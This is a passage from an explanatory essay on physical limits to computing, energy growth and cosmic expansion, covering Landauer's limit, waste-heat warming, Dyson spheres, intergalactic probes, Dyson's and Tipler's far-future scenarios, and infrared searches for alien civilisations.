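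Landauer's limit is the only one of these limits that people alive today might see reached. It could arrive sooner than the table's estimate, because a single multiplication on an AI chip takes many elementary steps. If it takes a thousand, and each erases a bit, the limit is about 37 years away. Cooling the chip reduces the energy needed for each erasure, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves. For growth to continue past this point, engineers would have to make reversible computing practical or give each machine more power.

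### A limit on whole civilisations

Lloyd's limits are per kilogram, so a civilisation could compute more by using more matter. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so events beyond a certain distance, called the cosmic event horizon, can never affect us. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much matter a civilisation could ever use, imagining machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home.

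A machine that travels more than halfway to the horizon can never send energy back to its origin. A sphere of half the horizon's radius contains an eighth of the volume, and the expansion of space weakens the returning radiation by a factor of eight on average. The civilisation can therefore collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, which is 1/64 of the energy in the matter inside the horizon.

Krauss and Starkman then divide this energy by Landauer's minimum energy per bit. That minimum falls with temperature, but an accelerating universe contains faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes a constant supply of energy. At this temperature, the division gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

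They conclude from this that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. They don't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Starting from a single bit, 399 doublings give about 1.3 × 10^120 bits and take 598 years at 18 months each. Starting from the number of bits that one of today's AI chips could process in a year would shorten this to about 490 years.

The bound assumes that the universe keeps accelerating as it does now. A fully reversible computer might also perform more operations than the number of bits it erases, although Krauss and Starkman get the same number by counting how many bits the collected energy could store. Still, 600 years is extremely generous, because machines that left Earth at the speed of light would by then have travelled 600 light-years, a tiny part of the way across our galaxy, and could have collected at most a minute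 fraction of the energy.

The same energy budget rules out Kurzweil's growth factor of 10^90 in 300 years, unless something can travel faster than light. Even if growth began with one chip and every kilogram computed at Lloyd's limit, it would take nearly 5,000 times the energy that Krauss and Starkman allow.

### Energy growth and the temperature of the Earth

Computing accounts for a small share of human energy use, and its growth could slow while other uses expand. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy therefore looks at total energy use, which has grown by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year over the past century. For convenience, he uses a rate of 2.3 percent, which multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years.

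Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A hotter planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the temperature rises until outgoing heat matches incoming heat. Murphy's formula for the average surface temperature in kelvin is

*T* = [(*F*(1 − *α*) + *p*) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33.

Here *F* is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), *α* is the share of it Earth reflects (0.293), σ is the constant that links temperature to radiated heat, and *p* is the heat humans generate. In 2000, *p* was about 0.1 watts per square metre of the disc Earth presents to the Sun. The final 33 is a fixed allowance for greenhouse gases. Increasing *p* tenfold every century gives these results.

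| Year | Human heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.01% | 15 °C |
| 2100 | 0.1% | 15 °C |
| 2200 | 1% | 16 °C |
| 2300 | 10% | 21 °C |
| 2400 | 104% | 65 °C |
| 2432 | 217% | 100 °C |
| 2500 | 1,040% | 229 °C |

If energy use keeps growing, the warming from its waste heat is barely noticeable for two centuries, but the oceans boil within the following 250 years. This holds whether the energy comes from coal, nuclear fusion or an undiscovered source, provided people use it on Earth.

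More careful climate physics changes the estimated date but not the conclusion. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that an Earth-like planet would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1 percent a year. They also find that a world powered entirely by sunlight that already reaches the ground would still warm, even with ideal solar panels, because the panels absorb light that the surface would otherwise have reflected. The extra heat would be only about 30 percent of the power supplied, but total power could never exceed the sunlight available. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay the limit by only a century at Murphy's growth rate.

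The assumed growth rate is the weak point of these projections. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, quoted by Balbi and Lingam, calculated in the 1960s that heat from human energy use would rival sunlight in less than two hundred years at the growth rate of the time. That implies a rate of roughly 5 percent a year. Energy use has grown more slowly since, and Murphy dates the same event about two centuries later than Budyko did.

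Moving industry into space would keep its waste heat off Earth, but energy use still couldn't grow forever. At 2.3 percent a year, it would reach the Sun's total output in about 1,300 years and that of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. Light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect that energy in time. Murphy's blog, Do the Math, shows how little time each expansion of supply adds. Once solar panels at 20 percent efficiency cover all the land, raising their efficiency to 100 percent allows 70 more years of growth, and covering the oceans as well adds another 55.

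Murphy does not expect any of this to happen. He calls the assumptions "deeply flawed" and uses them to show that growth in energy use must end within a period short compared with the history of civilisation. He thinks the end could be decades away, because population growth is slowing and fossil fuels are finite. The heat calculation doesn't support this separate claim, because a limit that takes effect in the 2400s is not evidence that growth will stop in the 2050s.

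### More economies than atoms

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky makes a similar argument about economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year, it would double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could have left it by then, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

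Faster growth would reach the same limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep growing for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few percent a year, which feels normal to us, must be a brief phase. He expects it to end in stagnation, explosive growth that soon reaches the limits, or collapse.

Some readers objected that economic growth does not necessarily require more atoms, since a better song or medicine can be worth more than the one it replaces without containing more matter. Murphy's argument faces the same objection, because growth in economic value does not necessarily produce more heat.

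Historical data give the objection some support. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) breaks down the growth in energy use from 1965 to 2020. Population grew by 1.54 percent a year and income per person by 1.73 percent, while output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent. Energy use therefore grew by about 2.07 percent a year (1.54 + 1.73 − 1.2). If the 1.2 percent improvement continued, a stable population could grow richer by 1.2 percent a year without using more energy.

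They also try to model where future improvements will come from. If ideas become harder to find slightly more slowly than in their balanced case, waste heat never becomes a constraint in the model. If ideas become harder to find slightly faster, the heat limit arrives in under 200 years. But the model keeps output growing at its historical rate and increases energy use to make up for any shortfall in innovation. An economy that was running out of ideas would probably grow more slowly instead of using enough energy to overheat the planet.

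Even at 1.2 percent a year, each unit of energy would have to produce about 150,000 times as much economic value after a thousand years as it does now. Ordinary efficiency gains can supply very little of that increase. Murphy notes that electric motors already convert 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Almost all the growth would have to come from things that people value highly and that need hardly any energy.

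Murphy doubts that the economy can keep growing indefinitely after energy use stops growing. If physical goods make up half the economy when energy use levels off, and the economy keeps growing tenfold each century, their share falls to 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two. He argues that food and fuel would become almost free, and one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price.

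This argument is weaker than Murphy's thermodynamics. The share of income spent on a good can shrink without its price falling, since a loaf of bread can cost the same while incomes rise tenfold. Rich countries already spend a much smaller share of income on food than they once did, and nobody has cornered the supply. Murphy would be right if people kept competing for a fixed stock of essentials as they grew richer, as they do for land in large cities. Whether they would do so for food and energy is a question of economics rather than physics.

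Karnofsky replies to the objection by estimating how valuable things would have to become. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a whole year of such seconds. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would produce this much value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still.

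He concedes that this is not a mathematical proof. *This can go on pt 2*, a reply on the Progress Forum, argues that we should distrust our intuitions when they conflict with such numbers. It defends an outcome missing from Karnofsky's three, in which growth slows but remains significant for thousands of years.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument about growth at a constant 2 percent, provided the figure measures real gains in what people value, as he stipulates. Official growth figures could keep rising for a very long time without anyone being 10^70 times better off, because statisticians compare each year's goods with those of the year before and multiply the results together. His calculation also depends on 2 percent growth compounding, so it does not rule out growth at a slower, declining rate.

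### A ceiling is not a forecast

Physical limits rule out endless exponential growth in energy use. Hardly anyone in this debate explicitly defends such growth, and even Noahpinion, an economics blog that criticises Murphy, accepts that it is impossible. Many forecasts nevertheless assume it without saying so.

These limits are far above current computing, with a factor of 10^25 between today's chip and Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer. A sceptic who argues that computing must level off soon therefore has to point to a much lower limit, such as the cost of chip factories or the heat that a conventional circuit gives off.

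Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat the room below a physical limit as a prediction that technology will reach it. Airliners stopped getting faster at less than a millionth of the speed of light because faster ones lacked buyers. Lloyd avoids this mistake by calling Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". His calculation only partly supports the claim that a computer could operate at the physical limits. It shows that energy and entropy do not rule out such a computer, but not that anyone could control it.

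### Problems that outgrow any computer

Suppose someone did build the ultimate laptop. Many problems would still defeat it, because the work they require grows faster than any computer can.

When a computer solves a puzzle of yes-or-no choices by trying every combination, each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. Doubling the computer's speed therefore lets it handle one more choice in the same time, and the 119 doublings between today's chip and the ultimate laptop would add only 119 choices. If the ultimate laptop had been running since the Big Bang, it could have checked every combination for a puzzle with about 227 choices. A puzzle with 400 choices has more combinations than Krauss and Starkman's limit on the number of bits a civilisation could process in its entire future.

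A cleverer method can sometimes avoid the search. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess, so no civilisation could play through them all. Programs still beat every human champion, because playing very well does not require perfect play. Quantum computers would also help. The best general quantum search method needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, which would roughly double the number of choices a machine could handle.

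Most computer scientists suspect that common practical problems, such as finding the best delivery route, always require such explosive amounts of work, but no one has proved it. There is a proof for some problems, including perfect play in a version of chess that extends to boards of any size. Greater intelligence could find better shortcuts only where they are mathematically possible.

Chaos limits prediction differently, because small measurement errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about forty days, the time errors take to double twenty times. A faster computer doesn't help once measurement error is what limits the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere may be even harder to predict,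 because errors at smaller scales grow faster. Forecasts might then have a fixed limit of a few weeks, however good the instruments.

This counts against the idea that enough computing power would let a mind foresee everything, but it is less of an obstacle to controlling a system. Physicists have kept chaotic systems close to a chosen state by measuring them continually and giving them small pushes. Small pushes are effective because these systems are so sensitive to small changes, which is also why long forecasts of them fail. The method only works if each correction arrives before the error has grown too large, which is much easier in a laboratory than across a galaxy.

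## Calculations of cosmic spread and survival

Lloyd's limits apply to matter that a civilisation already controls. To transform the universe as Kurzweil describes, intelligence would also have to capture the energy of stars, cross the space between galaxies and survive long enough to do both. Researchers have calculated what each would require, and some of the results depend on much safer assumptions than others.

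### Capturing a star

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by how much power they use. In the version most writers now follow, a Type I civilisation uses about as much power as the sunlight that reaches its planet, roughly 10^17 watts for Earth. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star (3.8 × 10^26 watts for the Sun), and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy, about 10^37 watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, several thousand times less than Type I. The scale measures only power, so a civilisation could move up the scale without becoming more intelligent.

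A Type II civilisation would need something like a Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960. The practical version is a swarm of separate collectors orbiting a star, not a solid shell. The collectors would re-emit the energy as infrared radiation. Das Gupta (2020) notes in *F. J. Dyson* that this radiation would be a likely sign of intelligence around another star.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give the most detailed plan for building a swarm and using it to settle other galaxies in *Eternity in six hours*. The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into mirrors, which send back power for more mining. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power lifts material,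 half the material is usable, and each load takes five years to become working collectors.

On these figures, one square kilometre of collector can lift enough material in five years to make about 670 square kilometres more. After six of these five-year rounds, the collectors would surround the Sun. This is consistent with Armstrong and Sandberg's result that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

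The timetable depends only weakly on the efficiency figures. If the whole process were a hundred times less efficient, each round would still multiply the collectors by about eight, and building the swarm would take roughly a century. The timetable depends much more on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that people can eventually automate any task they can perform, including building the factories. If even one essential step needed human crews, the swarm could grow only as fast as the crews did.

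### Launching the probes

The swarm would power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Earlier writers usually imagined settlers moving from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that reaching a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy than reaching a near one, because the probe coasts for nearly the whole journey.

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a mass of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. His design would take 500 years to copy itself.

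Stopping a probe is harder than launching it because the probe has to carry the fuel for stopping, and the fuel needed rises steeply with speed. A fission rocket that can stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes at launch, but stopping the same payload from 80 percent of light speed takes a rocket of 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type of rocket to a speed it can handle.

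| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The "six hours" in the paper's title refers to the fusion case, in which the launches would require six hours of the Sun's output. That energy would meet humanity's present needs for about 13 billion years, so it is a small amount only for a civilisation that already has the swarm. With the 500-tonne replicator, the launches would require about 900 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output. On arrival, the replicators would build new swarms and send probes to the other stars in their galaxy.

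The inputs to this calculation are not equally reliable.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Sun's output, Mercury's mass, energy needed to reach a given speed | Established physics |
| Distance a probe can cover while space expands | Established physics, if dark energy stays constant |
| Amount of dangerous dust between galaxies | Uncertain estimate from observations |
| Automated mining, with collectors ready in five years | Engineering guess |
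| A 30-gram replicator that still works after billions of years | Engineering guess |
| Rocket and launcher efficiency | Engineering guess |
| Somebody decides to do it | Assumed motive |

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the dust and the rockets the weakest parts of the plan. They assume that a fission rocket achieves 90 percent of its theoretical efficiency, while current reactor designs could exceed 50 percent. At 50 percent, the probe's mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes. The launches would then use about two days of the Sun's output instead of half an hour, which would still be easily feasible.

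More dust would be a bigger problem for the fastest probes. At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of an exploding grenade, and only about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journeys. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would mean sending about 700 trillion probes to each of the farthest galaxies.

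### Would anyone do it?

The argument so far supports a possibility claim. To support a trajectory claim, Armstrong and Sandberg also have to argue that some civilisation would want to carry out the plan. Their main argument is that a civilisation would need remarkable unity to abstain from expanding. Some group might want to spread its values or escape its rulers, and the rulers might send probes ahead to stop it. A civilisation might also expand to insure itself against disasters, or to prevent rivals from claiming the galaxies first.

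These are good reasons to doubt that every member of a large civilisation would stay at home, but they are less convincing as reasons to expect the universe to be transformed. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves imagine "police probes" that only prevent others from settling. Such probes could occupy billions of galaxies and leave almost every star as it was. A civilisation with a motive to reach a galaxy need not have a motive to turn its matter into computers.

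Armstrong and Sandberg mainly wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no aliens. The fact that we see none may itself be evidence against one of their assumptions.

### The part of the universe we can still affect

Even a perfect probe could not reach most of the galaxies we can see. In "The Edges of Our Universe" (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the size of the "affectable universe", the region that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach. Its edge is the cosmic event horizon, currently about 16.5 billion light-years away, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light-years. Since volume grows as the cube of distance, we can affect only about 5 percent of it. (Armstrong and Sandberg's maximum of 4.13 billion galaxies is lower because their probes are slower and they count only bright galaxies.)

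If nothing travels faster than light and dark energy stays constant, the literal version of Kurzweil's sixth epoch is impossible, because intelligence from Earth could reach at most one in twenty of the galaxies now visible. Intelligence in the rest would have to come from other civilisations.

The radius of the affectable universe, measured in today's distances, also shrinks by one light-year for every year of delay. That removes three or four galaxies a year, but a million years of delay would lose only about 0.02 percent of the total.

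Nick Bostrom had already estimated how many lives such a region might support in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that the collectors around one star could power 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at once, so each century of delay in colonizing it would mean about 10^38 fewer human lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. If people remained biological, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still be about 10^14 lives per second.

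The computing figure is physically conservative, since it allows each operation more than 100,000 times Landauer's minimum energy at room temperature. Bostrom's total is more open to question on philosophical grounds, because he counts simulated people as people and treats lives that never begin as a loss.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who accepts his figures should care far more about whether settlement ever happens than about when, because the stars will last for billions of years. He estimated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's result is consistent with this, since a delay of ten million years would put only about 0.2 percent of the affectable galaxies out of reach.

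### Thinking forever on a finite budget

The longest-lived stars will burn out and cool within about 10^14 years. In *Time without end* (1979), Dyson asked whether life could keep thinking after that with a finite store of energy. He assumed that the expansion of the universe was not accelerating, and nobody knew at the time that it was. Prospect's *The science of eternity* credits him with making the study of the remote future more respectable.

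Dyson's argument starts from a scaling rule. He assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at half its present temperature would have exactly the same experiences at half the speed. It would need only a quarter of the power, because each thought would take half the energy and thoughts would come half as often. Cooling therefore reduces the creature's power use more than it slows its thought.

A cold creature has trouble getting rid of waste heat. Dyson proved that the maximum power a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature. The heat from continuous thinking falls only with the square, so below a certain temperature the creature would overheat.

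Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping while its radiators kept working. He let both the temperature and the share of time awake fall in proportion to *t*^(−*p*), where *t* is the age of the universe. The number of thoughts per year then falls as *t*^(−2*p*), and energy use as *t*^(−3*p*). If *p* is more than 1/3 but no more than 1/2, the total number of thoughts is infinite but the total energy used is finite. Dyson chose *p* = 3/8, which gives the following schedule.

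| Age of universe (now = 1) | Temperature | Time awake | Thoughts per year (now = 1) | Energy still unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10^4 | 9.5 K | 3% | 1/1,000 | 32% |
| 10^8 | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 1/1,000,000 | 10% |
| 10^12 | 0.009 K | 0.003% | 1/1,000,000,000 | 3% |

By Dyson's estimate, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun gives off in about eight hours.

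An immortal society would also want to remember its past. A fixed number of atoms can store only a fixed number of digital bits, so Dyson suggested analogue memory, which stores information in a continuously varying quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, more digits of the angle become measurable, so the memory's capacity grows without limit, although very slowly.

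Dyson was open about how much he had assumed. The scaling rule was purely theoretical, and it requires consciousness to depend on a brain's structure rather than its material. He had no design for a creature that could live at a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. His calculation shows that finite energy alone does not rule out endless thought, but it does not show that endless thought is achievable.

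### Krauss and Starkman's reply

Twenty years later, after the discovery of cosmic acceleration, Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999) that Dyson's plan would fail. If acceleration continues at a constant rate, radiation from the event horizon, at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, sets a minimum temperature for life, as it does for computers. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

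On Dyson's schedule, life would not cool to the temperature limit until the universe was about 10^85 times its present age. By then, life would have had the equivalent of some 10^32 years of human experience, if nothing else had failed. The limit would make life finite rather than infinite, but it would not affect any period that people could plan for.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that life must end in any universe that expands forever, accelerating or not. They calculate that no machine can collect an infinite amount of energy from matter that thins out as space expands. Hibernating life needs an alarm clock, which will eventually break. A very cold radiator stops working properly when the wavelength of its heat becomes much larger than the radiator.

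Krauss and Starkman's most general argument concerns memory. Reversible computing could in principle allow thought without dissipating energy, but a civilisation with a finite memory must eventually erase something before it can learn or calculate anything new, and erasure dissipates at least the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle. Without erasing, it could only rearrange the same data forever, which they don't count as life.

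Krauss and Starkman's argument assumes that consciousness is a kind of computation, which they acknowledge might be wrong. In 2001 Dyson replied that their conclusion holds for digital life but not for analogue life. But his analogue memory, which relies on measuring angles between receding stars, is little help in an accelerating universe. Krauss and Starkman calculate that everything outside our local supercluster will become undetectable in a little more than two trillion years, after which nobody could make those measurements.

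They leave one possible escape, which is to create a new universe and send life or information into it. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues, in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, accept that every civilisation must die and calculate the chances of leaving a message for the next one. New regions of rapid expansion might form spontaneously in the far future, each producing new galaxies. But black holes would form far more often and swallow the message first. A sender would need more than e^(10^122) message containers (*e* is about 2.7) to have a good chance of getting one through.

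Deliberately collapsing matter to trigger a new region would improve the odds, but a message the length of a typical book would still take more attempts than there are particles in the visible universe. Garriga and colleagues see some hope in exotic forms of negative energy, because physicists don't know exactly how much of it can exist.

### The Omega Point

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued that life could be eternal in a collapsing universe. He took the name Omega Point from Teilhard de Chardin and set out the full theory in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). In his theory, minds could run ever faster as the universe shrinks and heats up, and so have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time. Dyson had rejected a collapsing universe partly because infinitely many thoughts would take infinite energy. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*,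 answers that the collapse would supply this energy, because gravitational energy becomes more negative without limit and frees an equal amount of positive energy.

Tipler claims that this will happen, not only that it could. Quantum mechanics does not allow information to disappear, but he argues that black holes would destroy it if they evaporated completely, which they would have time to do if the universe expanded forever. He infers that the universe must collapse without forming event horizons, which he thinks only intelligent life could arrange. He concludes that the laws of physics require life to survive until the end.

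Tipler's argument depends heavily on the premise that evaporating black holes destroy information, an idea that Stephen Hawking proposed and then abandoned in 2004. Tipler knows that many physicists reject it, and replies that a universe without event horizons would solve the problem without new laws of physics. This doesn't show that the universe lacks event horizons, because the problem could have a different solution.

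The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating directly challenged Tipler's Omega Point theory, which requires the expansion to stop and reverse. Tipler acknowledges that his theory would be false if the acceleration continued forever, but he argues that our descendants will stop it. He attributes the acceleration to the excess of matter over antimatter, which he says keeps the Higgs field (the field that gives particles their mass) from settling into its lowest energy state. He predicts that future civilisations will convert matter entirely into energy for their own use. Once enough matter is gone, he says, the field will settle and the universe will begin to collapse.

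This rescue requires several new assumptions. Nobody has converted matter into energy by the process Tipler describes, and few cosmologists accept his explanation of the acceleration. Matter would also have to disappear everywhere, including places our descendants can never reach. Tipler infers, mainly because his theory requires it, that other civilisations must exist there to convert that matter, the nearest of them roughly 10 billion light-years away. He does propose a laboratory test of his prediction that radiation left over from the Big Bang will pass through poor conductors more easily than ordinary heat radiation.

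The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed *The Physics of Immortality* for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". Krauss reviewed Tipler's later book, *The Physics of Christianity*, for *New Scientist* in 2007. He thought it more dangerous than nonsense because its sound descriptions of modern physics made its conclusions seem to follow. He objected that Tipler treats open questions as settled, including how gravity fits with quantum mechanics and what dark energy is. Krauss's criticism is more useful than Ellis's label because it identifies premises a reader can check.

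### If dark energy is changing

All the calculations that involve an event horizon assume that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, will never change. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported evidence that dark energy may be weakening. Its team combined distances based on nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars with measurements of supernovae and of radiation from the early universe. Changing dark energy fitted the data better than constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue.

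Weakening dark energy is a serious possibility but has not been established. In 2025, a recalibration of the supernovae behind the strongest result reduced its significance from 4.2 to 3.2 standard deviations, and physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery.

Even if DESI is right about the past, the effect on cosmic reach depends on how dark energy changes in the future. If its density settled at a quarter of today's value, the final horizon would be twice as far away as in the standard calculation and the minimum temperature half as high. If the formula that the DESI team fitted is extended into the future, dark energy fades away almost completely. The acceleration would then end, and a light signal could eventually reach any galaxy. A coasting probe could not reach them all, because expansion would keep reducing its speed relative to the galaxies ahead, so travellers would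 have to stop and launch new probes. Extending the formula is risky, however, because it was only meant to describe the past.

If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, the minimum temperature that blocks Dyson's plan would disappear. Krauss and Starkman's arguments about finite energy, broken alarm clocks and finite memory would still apply, because they don't depend on acceleration.

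In 2025 the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues revived the possibility of collapse by fitting a model in which the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years and ends about 20 billion years from now. This would give Tipler the collapse he needs without any action by our descendants. But it would also undermine his explanation of the universe's accelerating expansion, and life would still have to eliminate every event horizon before the end.

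## Searches for other civilisations as a test

If physics allows our descendants to spread between galaxies, it allows other civilisations to do the same. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so some civilisations could have begun long before ours. If intelligence commonly arises and then transforms its surroundings on a cosmic scale, astronomers should be able to see some of the results, but they have confirmed none. Searching for these results is one of the few ways to test a claim about the far future now.

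### The argument from absence

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart estimated that a spacefaring species could colonise the Milky Way in much less time than the galaxy has existed, and concluded that we are alone in it. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, point out that the same reasoning applies to other galaxies, most of which should either contain no spacefaring species or be full of them.

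Tipler strengthened the argument by proposing probes that copy themselves, so that the builders would pay for only one. A probe with today's rockets would take about 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. He estimated that successive copies would reach every star in the galaxy within 100 million years, or within a few million at a tenth of the speed of light. At today's speeds, crossing the galaxy would take closer to a billion years, but that is still short compared with the galaxy's age.

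The argument needs only one civilisation to launch, so any explanation based on motives has to hold for all of them. Tipler also claims that once a species leaves its planet, nothing can stop its expansion, because every star eventually dies. That doesn't follow, because the death of a star gives its inhabitants a reason to move to another star but no reason to occupy every star.

Kurzweil accepts the argument in *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasons that a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from its first radios to expansion at close to the speed of light. If others existed, some would be millions of years ahead of us and we would have noticed them. Like Hart, he concludes that there are probably no others, which he says puts us "in the lead".

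### What silence can show

A small example shows how much this conclusion depends on prior beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that intelligence is common and, independently, a 50 percent chance that it expands visibly. If both are true, a search has a 90 percent chance of finding something. Otherwise it finds nothing.

Before the search, the chance that both propositions are true is 25 percent. Finding nothing cuts the weight of that possibility to a tenth, from 0.25 to 0.025, while the other possibilities keep their combined weight of 0.75. The chance that both are true is now 0.025/0.775, or about 3 percent. The table repeats the calculation for different starting beliefs.

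| Common, before | Expands, before | Common, after | Expands, after | Both true, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 35% | 25%, then 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 16% | 83% | 45%, then 8% |
| 90% | 50% | 83% | 16% | 45%, then 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 6% | 48% | 5%, then 0.5% |

A search that finds nothing always removes most of the probability from the claim that intelligence is common and expands, but it cannot show which half of the claim is wrong. People who were already confident in expansion, such as Kurzweil, end up doubting that intelligence is common, while those who were confident that intelligence is common end up doubting expansion. Those who already thought intelligence was rare learn almost nothing about expansion. Because finding nothing never raises confidence in expansion, it doesn't support Kurzweil's forecast, even when it barely weakens it.

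If a region contains *N* civilisations on average, and each has a chance *p* of expanding visibly, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*Np*). Seeing none therefore constrains only the product *Np*, not *N* or *p* separately. For example, an empty sky is equally likely whether the region averages one civilisation that is certain to expand or a million that each have a one-in-a-million chance.

Our own galaxy is also a biased sample, because humans would probably never have evolved if probes had taken over the solar system a billion years ago. Distant galaxies are a fairer test because what happens in them has not affected whether we exist.

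### A hundred thousand galaxies

In 2010 NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at mid-infrared wavelengths, where a civilisation's waste heat should show up if its machinery is about as warm as a planet. Griffith and colleagues used its data for the G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), which covered about 100,000 galaxies that WISE could resolve as more than points. The only earlier published search of this kind covered 163 galaxies.

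The researchers began with 202,851 extended sources, then removed stars, image faults and crowded star-forming regions. They inspected 75,846 of the remaining images by eye and kept 563 of the reddest objects. For each one, they calculated the share of the galaxy's starlight that a civilisation would have to turn into heat to account for the infrared light. The share was never above 85 percent, and it was above 50 percent for only 50 galaxies.

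These limits are generous because the calculation attributes all the extra infrared to a civilisation, although dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared. Griffith and colleagues presumed that the 50 galaxies were dusty and forming many stars, but had not rigorously checked each one. Later that year, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett tested 93 of the survey's less familiar sources. Star formation produces radio waves and infrared light in a fairly fixed ratio, but waste heat would not be expected to. Most of the galaxies had the ratio expected from star formation.

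If the 100,000 galaxies are typical, probably fewer than about one in 33,000 has a civilisation using more than 85 percent of its starlight. This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence often fills galaxies in the way Kurzweil describes. It is much weaker evidence against more modest use, because the search would have missed a civilisation using a tenth of the starlight in a dusty spiral galaxy.

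### Seven stars and the galaxies behind them

A separate programme, Project Hephaistos, looks for partial Dyson spheres around single stars in the Milky Way. For this programme, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined data from WISE, the Gaia satellite and a near-infrared survey. They compared each star's brightness at different wavelengths with 220,745 models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres.

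| Stage of the search | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years | about 5 million |
| Detected at both of WISE's longest wavelengths | about 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a partial Dyson sphere | 11,243 |
| Not inside a glowing cloud | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or other problems | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

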